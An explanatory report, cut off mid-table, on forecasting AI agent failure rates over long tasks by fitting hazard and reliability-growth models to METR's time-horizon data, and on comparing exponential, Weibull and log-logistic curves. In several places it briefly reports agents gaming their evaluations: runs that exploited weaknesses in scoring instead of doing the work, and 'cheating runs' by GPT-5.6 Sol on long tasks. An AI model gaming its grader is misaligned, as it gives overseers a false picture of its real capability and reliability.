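# Forecasting AI agent failure rates over long tasks with reliability engineering models

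## What is a failure rate when an AI agent attempts a long task?

Reliability engineers study how and when products and systems fail. They estimate the probability that a pump, an aircraft engine or a computer program will work for a given period under given conditions. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, read the results and take further actions until it submits an answer. Agents now attempt tasks that would take a skilled person hours, and people who delegate these tasks want to know how often the agents will fail.

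Two families of reliability models might forecast agent failure rates. Hazard models describe how the chance of failure builds up over a stretch of work, while reliability growth models describe how failures become rarer as developers find and repair faults. Engineers developed both for use on machines and conventional software, but the data on agents have a different form. The best-known data come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that times people on software tasks and records how often agents complete the same tasks.

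A failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) counts unauthorised actions and correct answers that rest on invalid reasoning as failures, but counts an agent as successful if it notices a gap in its reasoning and asks for human review. METR counts a run as a failure only if its final result falls short of the task's passing score. The rates below use METR's kind of definition, so they leave out any harm an agent does on the way to a passing result.

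### Hazard, cumulative hazard and survival

Take a device that starts work at time 0 and fails at some unknown later moment. The survival curve S(t) is the probability that it still works at time t. The hazard h(t) is the rate of failure at t among devices that have lasted until t. Over a very short interval Δ, a working device fails with probability of about h(t)Δ, so

S(t + Δ) ≈ S(t) × (1 − h(t)Δ).

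Subtract S(t) from both sides, divide by Δ and let Δ shrink to zero. The result is dS/dt = −h(t)S(t), or equivalently d(ln S)/dt = −h(t). Since the device works at the start, S(0) = 1 and ln S(0) = 0. Integrating from 0 to t gives ln S(t) = −H(t), where H(t), the cumulative hazard, is the area under h between 0 and t. Therefore

S(t) = exp(−H(t)).

The derivation holds for a hazard of any shape. Suppose 100 devices start, and the hazard is 0.30 per hour in the first hour and 0.10 per hour in the next three.

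| Hour | Hazard per hour | Cumulative hazard at end | Share still working | Failures in the hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 74% | 26 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 67% | 7 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 61% | 6 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 55% | 6 |

At a hazard of 0.30 per hour, 26 of 100 devices fail in the first hour rather than 30, because fewer devices remain at risk as the hour goes on. A constant hazard of 0.15 per hour, the simplest model, would also leave 55% after four hours. The success rate at one task length therefore determines the cumulative hazard up to that length, but not how the hazard changes along the way.

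For agents, task length replaces age, and the success curve replaces the survival curve. The success curve S(t) is the share of tasks of length t that the agent completes. Whether this substitution is valid depends on how METR collects its data.

### Failure per hour and failure per task

For a pump that runs all day, engineers count failures per hour of operation. For a standby generator, they usually count the share of starts that fail, because it has to start when the power goes out. An AI agent's failures can be counted either way, and the choice can reverse which of two agents looks more reliable. Suppose agent A completes 90 of 100 half-hour tasks and agent B completes 55 of 100 four-hour tasks. B fails more often per task, 45% against 10%. But dividing the cumulative hazard, −ln(success rate), by the task length gives −ln(0.90)/0.5 = 0.21 per hour for A and −ln(0.55)/4 = 0.15 per hour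 for B, so B has the lower hourly rate.

The hours in that calculation are hours of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. If agent B needs 40 minutes for a four-hour task, its 0.15 failures per human hour become 0.9 per hour of running time. Exposure, the amount of use over which one counts failures, therefore needs a stated unit. Pan and colleagues list miles, task-hours and tool calls as possible units. They add that AI incident records rarely include exposure, so they provide counts of failures rather than rates.

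A failure rate also depends on what counts as one task. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. Someone who gives an agent the whole batch has a thousand hours of exposure and should expect failures in proportion. But results on the batch give no information about how the agent would do on what METR considers a long task, a single job in which each repair exposes a new problem.

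### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for estimating how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The length of a task is its human time t, the time a skilled person needs to complete it. The 50% horizon, T50, is the human time at which the agent's fitted success rate is 50%.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) breaks these down into 157 tasks from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning problems; 5 from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems rated at eight hours each; and 66 "software atomic actions", single decisions that take a person one to thirty seconds. One three-second task is to pick the shell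 script out of four file names. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples the rules for converting data from one format to another, then write a program that does the conversion. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster by writing custom code for graphics processors.

To get human times, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. On HCAST tasks, they earn bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes of two hours and eight hours give a human time of four hours, rather than the ordinary average of five. It gives RE-Bench tasks a fixed time of eight hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that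 METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise agents' horizons by 28–47%.

The human time for a task also depends on who does it. The professionals METR times start each task without prior context, as a new contractor would. When Kwa and colleagues compared groups on real issues from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, so a two-hour task on METR's scale might take someone who knows the code twenty minutes.

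Each agent then attempts each task several times, about eight in the original study and six in METR's current procedure, with limits on running time and the amount of text it may process. A program scores the result. When a task allows partial scores, METR sets the passing mark at human level and counts any lower score as a failure, regardless of partial progress. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent exploited a weakness in the scoring instead of doing the work, and rescore those runs.

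To the pass-or-fail results METR fits a log-logistic curve:

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/T50)^β).

At t = T50 the bracket equals 2 and the success rate is one half. The slope β sets how steeply success falls on either side. The log-odds of success, ln(S/(1 − S)), fall linearly with ln t, so this is an ordinary logistic regression on the logarithm of human time. METR fits T50 and β separately for each agent by maximum likelihood. It weights each task by one over the square root of the size of its family, so sixteen near-identical tasks count as much as four unrelated ones. It computes confidence intervals by repeating the fit on random resamples of families, tasks and runs.

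The same curve yields a horizon for any success rate p. Setting S(t) = p gives (t/T50)^β = 1/p − 1, and hence

T_p = T50 × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

T80 is T50 multiplied by (1/4)^(1/β), and T99 is T50 multiplied by (1/99)^(1/β). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a T50 of 59 minutes and a T80 of about 15 minutes, which implies a β close to 1. Its T99 would then be about 36 seconds, but that figure follows from the shape of the curve and almost no data supports it.

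The curve has only two parameters to fit tasks lasting from seconds to days, so results on short tasks can change the estimates for long ones. When METR counted every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026) on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the model's T50 fell from twelve hours to nine, while its T80 nearly doubled to over two hours. Occasional failures on trivial tasks had flattened the curve, and without them it dropped more steeply. Until March 2026, METR's fit also included a penalty on β that made all the curves slightly too shallow. Removing it cut the T50 of recent models by up to 20%.

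### What the suite can no longer measure

The 228 tasks are now largely too easy for agents. Only 31 have a human time of eight hours or more, METR timed people on just five of those, and no task exceeds thirty hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a T50 of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When an agent passes most of the longest tasks, there is little data to constrain the upper part of its curve. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. METR also says that horizons at 99% reliability and above cannot be fitted at all without much larger and better benchmarks.

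In November 2026 METR published new measurements by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. In one new task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The human times for the longest tasks are estimates, and experts grade tasks such as designing an evaluation by judgement instead of with an automatic test. Both changes make it harder to say exactly where, and at what task length, an agent failed.

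### Why these are not lifetime data

In an ordinary life test, an engineer starts many copies of one device and records when each one fails. Copies still working at the end are counted as lasting longer than the test. METR's records are produced differently, although both kinds of data give a curve that falls from near 100% towards zero.

The horizontal axis shows how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent has been running. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the results of 26 models with a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale elsewhere. This suggests that human minutes are an uneven measure of difficulty. Reading the result as a survival curve would mean that agents hardly ever fail between the second and thirtieth minute of a task and then begin failing again,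 which seems less likely.

Each task also appears at only one length. METR does not stop an agent one hour into an eight-hour task and grade its work so far. Statisticians have methods for a related kind of data, called current status data. For example, an inspector might test each sealed battery once and learn only whether it is dead. With enough batteries of different ages, the inspector can still estimate S(t), because the three-year-old batteries were once one-year-old batteries of the same make. But the first hour of an eight-hour task is not guaranteed to resemble a one-hour task.

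The record does not include the moment of failure, which could be hard to define even with full transcripts. Kwa and colleagues sorted 31 failed runs of GPT-4 and 32 of o1, two OpenAI models, by cause. In twelve of the GPT-4 runs, the agent repeated an action that had already failed, and in sixteen of the o1 runs, it gave up too early. Other runs failed because the plan could never have worked. A bad plan dooms a run near its start, and giving up ends it at a definite point, but a loop of repeated actions has no obvious moment of failure. Unlike a dead battery, an agent can also repair its own errors.

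Reading the success curve as a survival curve requires the prefix assumption, which is that a task of length t behaves like the first t minutes of a longer task. Under this assumption, the success rates in the table above, 67% on two-hour tasks and 55% on four-hour tasks, would mean that if an agent has not failed halfway through a four-hour task, it has a 0.55/0.67 = 82% chance of finishing it. If the assumption is false, the ratio only compares success rates on two different sets of tasks and doesn't give an agent's chance of finishing.

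There are good reasons to doubt it. The first 56 minutes of the graphics-processor task are not spent writing a data converter, and they do not produce a result that anyone could score. Long tasks may be harder from the first minute, in which case success would fall with task length even if an agent's risk of failure did not build up during a run.

Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time a human needs for a task accounts for about 83% of the variation in tasks' average success rates. But they also rated tasks on sixteen signs of real-world "messiness", such as unfamiliar situations or limited resources, and each extra sign lowered success by about eight percentage points relative to what length alone would predict. METR also tried a Weibull curve, a standard survival model, treating failure as death, and it predicted unseen tasks about as well as the log-logistic curve. That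 supports using the Weibull formula to summarize success rates, but testing the prefix assumption would require grades at checkpoints inside long tasks.

### Two forecasts and their assumptions

One kind of forecast uses an agent's record on shorter tasks to predict how often the same agent will fail on longer ones, for example using tasks of up to ten hours to predict failures at forty. Hazard models address this. The other kind predicts how much less often a newer version will fail at the same task length, such as next year's agent at ten hours. Reliability growth models address this, treating retraining or a change of tools as a repair. Either forecast can be accurate when the other is wrong. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the success curves are fitted without release dates. METR's well-known trend, in which T50 doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, appears only when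 the separately fitted horizons are plotted by release date.

Both forecasts become much easier if failures are independent, and the word has three uses here that are easy to confuse.

Steps are independent if the chance of an error at one step does not depend on what happened at earlier steps. The chance of an error-free run is then the product of the steps' success probabilities. For example, an agent with a 99% chance of success at each of 100 steps has a 37% chance of completing them all without an error.

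Runs are independent if, for a given agent and task, the result of one attempt does not change the odds for the next. Even when runs are independent, their results on the same task will agree far more often than a forecaster who knows only the task's length would expect by chance, because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a T50 of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, six runs would all succeed on only one task in 64.

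Agents fail independently if one agent's failure at a task does not make another's more likely. This was not the case in METR's data, where Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.73 between the success rates of different models across tasks, and 0.40 after allowing for task length and each model's general ability. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended strongly to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure probabilities underestimates how often they all fail. For example, two agents that each fail on 10% of tasks would both fail on 1% of tasks if they were independent, but on 4.6% if their failures had a correlation of 0.4.

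Stationarity means that the failure process keeps the same rate, which within a task means a constant hazard. Independence between steps does not guarantee this, because an agent's errors might be unrelated and still become more frequent towards the end of a long task. Across the period of a forecast, stationarity means that the agent, its tools and the mix of tasks stay as they were during data collection. Pan and colleagues consider evidence of reliability valid only while those conditions remain materially unchanged, and for agents they change often.

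When METR moved its tests to different software for running agents, two of the five models it compared, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly lower on the same tasks. METR also enlarged its task suite. Together, the new software, the larger suite and run-to-run noise raised the estimated T50 of GPT-5 by 55% and lowered that of a 2023 version of GPT-4 by 57%, although neither model had changed. A forecaster who compared an old estimate for GPT-4 with a new one for GPT-5 would have mistaken part of that revision for progress between versions.

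## How does an agent's success rate fall as tasks get longer?

The simplest way to forecast an agent's success on longer tasks is to assume a constant hazard, meaning that each extra minute a human would need for the task adds the same risk of failure. Ord (2025) applied this assumption to METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* If the assumption holds, an agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is enough to calculate its success rate at any task length and its horizon at any level of reliability. Ord has since given up the constant hazard, but it remains a useful baseline for describing how success falls.

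### A chain of steps that must all succeed

Suppose a task consists of n steps and one failed step ruins the whole task. If the steps are independent and the agent gets through each with probability q, it completes the task with probability q^n. If each step takes a person δ minutes, a task of human time t has t/δ steps, so

S(t) = q^(t/δ) = exp(−λt), with λ = −ln(q)/δ.

Here λ is the hazard, and it is the same at every t. At t = T50 the success rate is one half, so λ = ln 2/T50 and

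S(t) = 2^(−t/T50).

An agent that gets through each ten-minute step with probability 0.95 completes 74% of one-hour tasks, 54% of two-hour tasks and 29% of four-hour tasks. Its T50, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is 10 × ln(0.5)/ln(0.95) = 135 minutes. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to produce two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of finishing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both.

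The model requires only that the chance of success depend on the total human time, however the task is divided, so the steps can differ in length and difficulty. An hour's work must carry the same risk as six ten-minute pieces, or as one twenty-minute piece and forty one-minute pieces. If S(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, then S(a + b) = S(a) × S(b) for any lengths a and b. The exponential is the only continuous falling curve with this property.

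Under the prefix assumption, the equation also implies that an agent three hours into a task is exactly as likely to fail in the next minute as one that has just started. Ord calls this surprising for a reasoning agent. He also suggests that, if the model is right, agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes, because in the model a single failed step fails the whole task.

Setting S(t) = p gives the horizon for any success rate:

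T_p = T50 × ln(p)/ln(0.5).

T80 is therefore 0.322 × T50, or about a third of it. T90 is about a seventh of T50, T99 about a seventieth, and T99.9 about a seven-hundredth. When failures are rare, the chance of failure is almost proportional to task length, so making failure ten times less likely requires a task about a tenth as long.

Ord combined these ratios with METR's seven-month doubling time and estimated that T99 reaches any given length about four years after T50 does. Progress has since sped up, and METR now estimates a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. That would shorten the lag to a little over two years. Both estimates of the lag depend on the ratio of T99 to T50, which METR has never measured.

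### Ord's evidence

Ord laid exponential curves over METR's plots of six agents' success rates. The exponential curves fitted some agents better than METR's log-logistic curves and others worse, and he judged the two about equal overall. He preferred the exponential because it is the simplest survival curve and has one adjustable parameter instead of two. However, he gave no measure of how well either curve fitted, and called for a formal statistical comparison.

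Ord made one numerical check of the constant hazard assumption. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a T50 of 59 minutes, so a constant hazard would give it a T80 of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

The people METR timed did not fit the constant-hazard pattern. Their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would leave them with about 0.4% at twelve hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better than AI agents at correcting earlier errors, but he also pointed out that the human curve averages over people of different ability. Even if each person had a constant hazard, the weaker ones would fail on shorter tasks, and the average would fall more slowly than an exponential.

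Ord proposed only that the hazard was roughly constant. He did not know whether the pattern would hold outside METR's suite, where a program scores every task, agents work alone and resource limits are loose.

### GPT-5 and six later agents

METR estimates GPT-5's T50 at 2 hours 17 minutes. A constant hazard would put its T80 at about 44 minutes. LessWrong user tdko reports in *tdko's shortform* that METR's published T80 is 25 minutes, with a 95% interval from 8 to 65 minutes. The constant-hazard prediction is higher than the published figure but within the 95% interval.

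Part of the gap came from the penalty on β that METR removed in March 2026. According to tdko, removing it raised T80 a little. If it also lowered GPT-5's T50 by 10–20%, as it did for some recent agents, a constant hazard rate would imply a T80 of 35 to 40 minutes, which is probably still too high. GPT-5's T50 is higher on METR's larger suite, but the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals (METR, 2026).

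Newer agents are a better test because their figures come from the corrected fit. The table lists the horizons that Metavert took from METR's data file in October 2026, along with the T80 each agent would have if its hazard were constant.

| Agent | T50 | T80 from METR's fit (95% interval) | T80 if the hazard were constant | T80/T50 from METR's fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h | 49 min (21–105) | 95 min | 0.17 |
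| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h | 66 min (32–132) | 114 min | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h | 70 min (27–170) | 232 min | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h | 90 min (52–159) | 124 min | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h | 54 min (24–109) | 110 min | 0.16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 h | 3.1 h (1.6–6.7) | 5.6 h | 0.18 |

For four of the six agents, the constant-hazard figure falls inside METR's interval for T80. However, it is too high for all six, by 38% to more than 200%. Random error would be unlikely to push all six estimates in the same direction if they were unrelated, but they are related because all the agents attempted the same tasks.

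The slope β also indicates that these agents fail more often on short tasks than a constant hazard would predict from their T50, and less often on long ones. If success fell exponentially, the log-odds of success would fall with ln t at a slope that steepens from about 1 on very short tasks to 1.39 at T50. The ratios in the table imply values of β between 0.60 (Opus 4.6) and 0.96 (Gemini 3.1 Pro), so all six fitted curves are flatter than an exponential is at any point.

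### A hazard that can change

The Weibull curve is the usual next step after the exponential in survival analysis. It has the form

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ),

where s sets the length scale and κ the shape. The cumulative hazard is (t/s)^κ, and its derivative is the hazard:

h(t) = (κ/s) × (t/s)^(κ−1).

With κ = 1 this is constant and the curve is Ord's exponential. With κ above 1 the hazard rises, as it does for a part that wears out. With κ below 1 it falls. At κ = 0.6, for example, the hazard drops by 24% each time the length doubles. The horizons become

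T_p = T50 × (ln(p)/ln(0.5))^(1/κ).

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton, an analyst outside METR, fitted this curve and METR's log-logistic to the agents' results. His estimate of κ was below 1 for every agent and about 0.37 for the people METR had timed. With a T50 of an hour and a half, a κ of 0.37 gives a 22% success rate at twelve hours, which agrees with what Ord saw in the human data. Hamilton warned that he was estimating two correlated parameters from limited data, especially for early agents that failed almost everything. In February he repeated the fits with newly released data, and the findings barely changed.

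Hamilton also compared the fit of the two curves using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Both curves have two parameters, so the penalties cancel. The Weibull fitted better for seven agents and the log-logistic for seven. When he fitted all the agents together in one hierarchical model, the log-logistic did slightly better.

This near-tie doesn't cast doubt on the falling hazard. If METR's log-logistic is read as a survival curve, its cumulative hazard is ln(1 + (t/T50)^β), and its hazard falls throughout the task whenever β is 1 or less. The two curves differ in how quickly the hazard falls.

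Ord accepted Hamilton's result in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every agent. A better fit alone would not have been enough, because the Weibull includes the exponential as a special case and can always fit at least as well. The agreement across agents is weaker evidence than it looks, since agents tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. If METR's suite contains some unusually hard short tasks or easy long ones, they will flatten every agent's curve. As Ord noted in his original paper, mixing easy and hard tasks of the same length can also produce a κ below 1 even when no single task has a falling hazard.

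Hamilton put κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest agents, while Ord wrote of values clustered around 0.6. METR's published horizons allow a rough check, because inverting the formula above gives κ = ln(0.322)/ln(T80/T50). The result is 0.49 for Opus 4.6, 0.78 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and between 0.61 and 0.68 for the other four agents in the table. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it is 0.83. These estimates are approximate because METR's horizons come from log-logistic fits, but they suggest that 0.6 to 0.7 is typical and that Ord's figure is slightly low. The value of κ matters most at high reliability. With a T50 of eight hours, T99 is 25 seconds if κ is 0.6 and more than four minutes if κ is 0.9.

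Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a lower κ than other agents, closer to the human value, because its T50 was high but its T80 was only average. Hamilton's estimate of its κ was similar to those for the other agents. This puzzled Ord, who suspected noise in the results of individual agents.

Equal doubling times for T50 and T80 are not evidence that the hazard is constant within a task, because any success curve that stretches to the right without changing shape will produce them. In METR's original data, the two horizons doubled at almost the same rate, every 212 and 213 days. Ord argued for a constant hazard partly by pointing out that this would happen if developers halved a constant hazard every seven months. The web version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) also claims that dividing the hazard by some factor at every point multiplies all the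 horizons by that same factor, whatever the shape of the curve. This is true only for a constant hazard. Under the Weibull formula with κ = 0.6, halving the hazard everywhere multiplies every horizon by 2^(1/0.6), or about 3.2.

### METR's comparison of curves

In March 2026 Alexander Barry compared METR's curve with eleven alternatives in an analysis for METR. Some keep the log-logistic form but restrict it, for example by giving all agents the same slope, or by multiplying every predicted success rate by 0.995 so that even a trivial task carries some chance of failure. Others use a different formula, such as a Weibull curve, or a Cauchy curve, which approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly than the log-logistic. Barry also tried fits that minimise squared error, which reduces the influence of surprising failures, and methods that assume no formula, such as averaging the results of all tasks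 within a factor of two in length. None of the alternatives was an exponential, so the analysis did not directly test Ord's original model.

Estimates of T50 for Opus 4.6, the agent nearest the limits of the suite, differed by a factor of about 1.5 across reasonable methods, and estimates of T80 differed by a factor of 2. Most of the alternative methods lowered T50 and raised T80. Estimates for other agents generally changed less.

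To see which curves predict best, Barry removed all of an agent's attempts on one family of similar tasks, refitted the curve to the remaining results and predicted how the agent would do on the missing family. He repeated this for every family and every agent. Leaving out whole families matters because near-copies of a task in the training data would make prediction too easy. The log-logistic with a shared slope had the lowest error on both measures he used. The Weibull, most of the other log-logistic versions and one of the formula-free methods came next, with similar errors.

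The shared slope's success suggests that much of the variation in slope between agents is noise. Barry's predictions kept improving as he pulled the separate slopes closer to their average. The very low T80/T50 ratio of Opus 4.6 may therefore be weak evidence about that model in particular, and the same may be true of the Opus 4.5 result that puzzled Ord. The horizons Barry reports for the shared-slope fit imply a β of about 0.84, so the curve is again flatter than any exponential.

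In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian repeated this comparison more strictly. They withheld the results on each group of task families for all agents at once, so the shared slope could not benefit from other agents' results on the missing tasks. The shared slope still beat separate slopes on eleven of twelve measures of predictive accuracy. They then replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve that all agents share, which beat the shared slope on all twelve.

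Most of that improvement came from agents with a T50 between 2 and 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o. A log-logistic curve has to keep falling across the plateau in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes, as would an exponential or Weibull curve. For the strongest agents, whose success rates fall mainly on longer tasks, the flexible curves and the log-logistic are nearly the same. The choice between simple formulas therefore matters least for the agents people now use, at least within the range of task lengths METR has tested.

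### Why the fitted curves may be too flat

Fitted curves can be flatter than the true relationship between length and success, which would make κ look too low. One cause is failure on very easy tasks, which METR's maximum-likelihood fit penalizes heavily. The penalty for each failure is −ln(1 − p), where p is the success rate the curve predicts, so it rises from 0.7 when p is 50% to 6.9 when p is 99.9%.

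When Barry erased Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes, the agent's T80/T50 ratio rose from 0.10 to somewhat more than 0.22. That is still below the 0.32 that a constant hazard implies, even though erasing those failures makes the agent look more reliable than it was.

Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. If some tasks listed at four hours really take two and others eight, the success rate at four hours averages over easier and harder tasks. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take within a factor of about three of a task's true time. Where METR relies on an expert's guess instead, 80% of the guesses are within a factor of four. The longest listed times are also more likely to be overestimates, because overestimating a task's time makes it more likely to rank among the longest.

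Barry estimated the effect of noise in the human times by adding more noise, recording how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, this lowered the T50 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised the T80 by 9%, to 76 minutes. The extrapolation is very uncertain. In some simulations the extra noise made no difference, and in others it more than doubled the T50.

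The same method allows a rough correction of κ. The horizons from Barry's Weibull fit to Opus 4.6 imply a κ of about 0.50 before the noise adjustment and about 0.66 after it. Noise in the human times could therefore explain a good part of this agent's apparent departure from a constant hazard, though it doesn't seem to explain all of it. Barry also combined the noise adjustment with the 0.995 ceiling and dropped the tasks whose text is public, which gave a T80/T50 ratio of 0.23, the highest among the noise-adjusted versions he reported for Opus 4.6.

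A constant hazard could look like a falling one if the agent also failed some tasks for reasons unrelated to length, which would put a ceiling on its success rate. With a ceiling of 0.9, the T80/T50 ratio would be 0.20, similar to what METR finds, but the agent would have to fail one trivial task in ten. With a ceiling of 0.995, the ratio would be 0.317, almost the same as with no ceiling.

### One agent, three curves

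The table gives the other horizons of a hypothetical agent with a T50 of eight hours, assuming a constant hazard, a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 or a log-logistic curve with β = 0.8. These κ and β values are close to the estimates above.

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T99 | 7 minutes | 25 seconds | 92 seconds |
| T90 | 73 minutes | 21 minutes | 31 minutes |
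| T80 | 2.6 hours | 1.2 hours | 1.4 hours |
| T50 | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| T20 | 19 hours | 33 hours | 45 hours |
| Success rate at 40 hours | 3% | 16% | 22% |

The Weibull's T80, for instance, is 8 × 0.322^(1/0.6) = 1.2 hours, and the log-logistic's is 8 × (1/4)^(1/0.8) = 1.4 hours.

These two curves are nearly indistinguishable in the middle, with success rates of 74% and 75% at two hours and 35% and 36% at sixteen. They agree because the log-odds of a Weibull fall at a slope of 1.39κ at T50, which is 0.83 when κ is 0.6, so any fit that matches the central data will pair a κ of 0.6 with a β close to 0.8. The constant hazard is easier to distinguish, since it gives 84% at two hours and 25% at sixteen.

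The curves separate on short tasks because the chance of failure falls at a different rate on each as tasks get shorter. When t is small, that chance is about 0.69 × (t/T50) with a constant hazard, 0.69 × (t/T50)^0.6 on the Weibull curve and (t/T50)^0.8 on the log-logistic. Making failures ten times rarer therefore requires shortening the task by a factor of 10, 46 or 18 respectively. At 99.9% reliability, the horizon is 42 seconds with a constant hazard, five seconds on the log-logistic and half a second on the Weibull curve, which is shorter than any task in METR's suite.

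In this example, the Weibull's T99 is a little over a quarter of the log-logistic's. Ord reports a larger gap, with the Weibull's T99 a twentieth of the log-logistic's. The gap widens as the fitted curves get flatter. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

Multiplying the log-logistic curve in the table by 0.995, which caps the success rate at 99.5%, lowers T99 from 92 seconds to 39 if the other parameters stay the same. T99.9 no longer exists, because the agent cannot reach 99.9% at any task length.

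### Which parts of the curve the data constrain

METR's data constrain the shape of the curve best where success rates are between about 20% and 80%. Hamilton found that the Weibull and log-logistic models gave almost the same horizons in that range. The data are also evidence against an exponential curve for most agents, but weaker evidence than the raw T80/T50 ratios suggest, because errors in human times and failures on easy tasks explain part of the gap between those ratios and the one an exponential predicts.

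The position of the curve is less certain than its shape. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error in human completion times as large as the typical spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would scale T50 and T80 equally, so their ratio would not change, but it would matter a lot to anyone deciding whether to trust an agent with a particular two-hour task.

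For the strongest agents, even the middle of the curve depends on a few tasks. When Barry removed the public tasks, the T50 of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the change came from the five RE-Bench problems, on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5, with the success rate on one rising from 0% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry thinks Opus 4.6 may simply be good at this kind of optimisation problem.

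Repeated runs of the same task add less information than independent runs would. Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's runs on a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if runs had been independent with success rates given by the shared-slope curve. Estimating the curve more precisely for long tasks would therefore take more long tasks, because running the existing ones more often would help little.

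Scoring also affects the results for long tasks. Metavert reports that METR reviewed the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, METR obtained a T50 of about 11 hours when it counted cheating runs as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. They differ far more than any of Barry's curves differ from each other. Kinniment and colleagues have since added longer tasks, but the published comparisons of curves all use the earlier suite.

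METR has too few short tasks to measure failure rates around 1%. METR says adding more is difficult because reliable human completion times are hard to get for very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Measuring such low failure rates also takes many trials, even when every task works properly.

Extrapolating the Weibull curve to short tasks can produce large errors, as the human data show. With a T50 of an hour and a half and a κ of 0.37, the curve predicts that skilled people will fail 12% of one-minute tasks, and it puts their T99 at 0.06 seconds. Yet the research on human reliability that METR used to choose its ceiling suggests that people fail trivial tasks only once in 100 or 200 attempts. The curve greatly overestimates how often people fail one-second tasks, even though it fits their results well at twelve hours, and there is no reason to expect it to do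 better for agents.

Data like METR's could support a forecast that the eight-hour agent in the table would succeed on roughly 75% of two-hour tasks, provided the new tasks resemble those in the suite. But the agent's estimated T99 would be 25 seconds, 92 seconds or seven minutes, depending on which formula the forecaster chose.

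## Does the falling hazard belong to the agent or to the mix of tasks?

The curves fitted to METR's data imply a hazard that falls as tasks get longer. This could be because agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, as Ord concluded, or because each task has a constant hazard and some tasks are harder than others. The two explanations lead to different forecasts. Halving an agent's hazard on every task would multiply every horizon by 3.2 if the hazard falls within each task with a Weibull shape of 0.6, but would only double every horizon if each task has its own constant hazard.

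### How constant hazards can average to a falling one

Suppose an agent attempts equal numbers of easy and hard tasks. The hazard is 0.1 per hour on the easy ones and 2 per hour on the hard ones, whatever their length. The overall success rate is then the average of two exponential curves:

S(t) = ½ exp(−0.1t) + ½ exp(−2t).

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Overall success | Share of successes that are easy tasks | Apparent hazard per hour |
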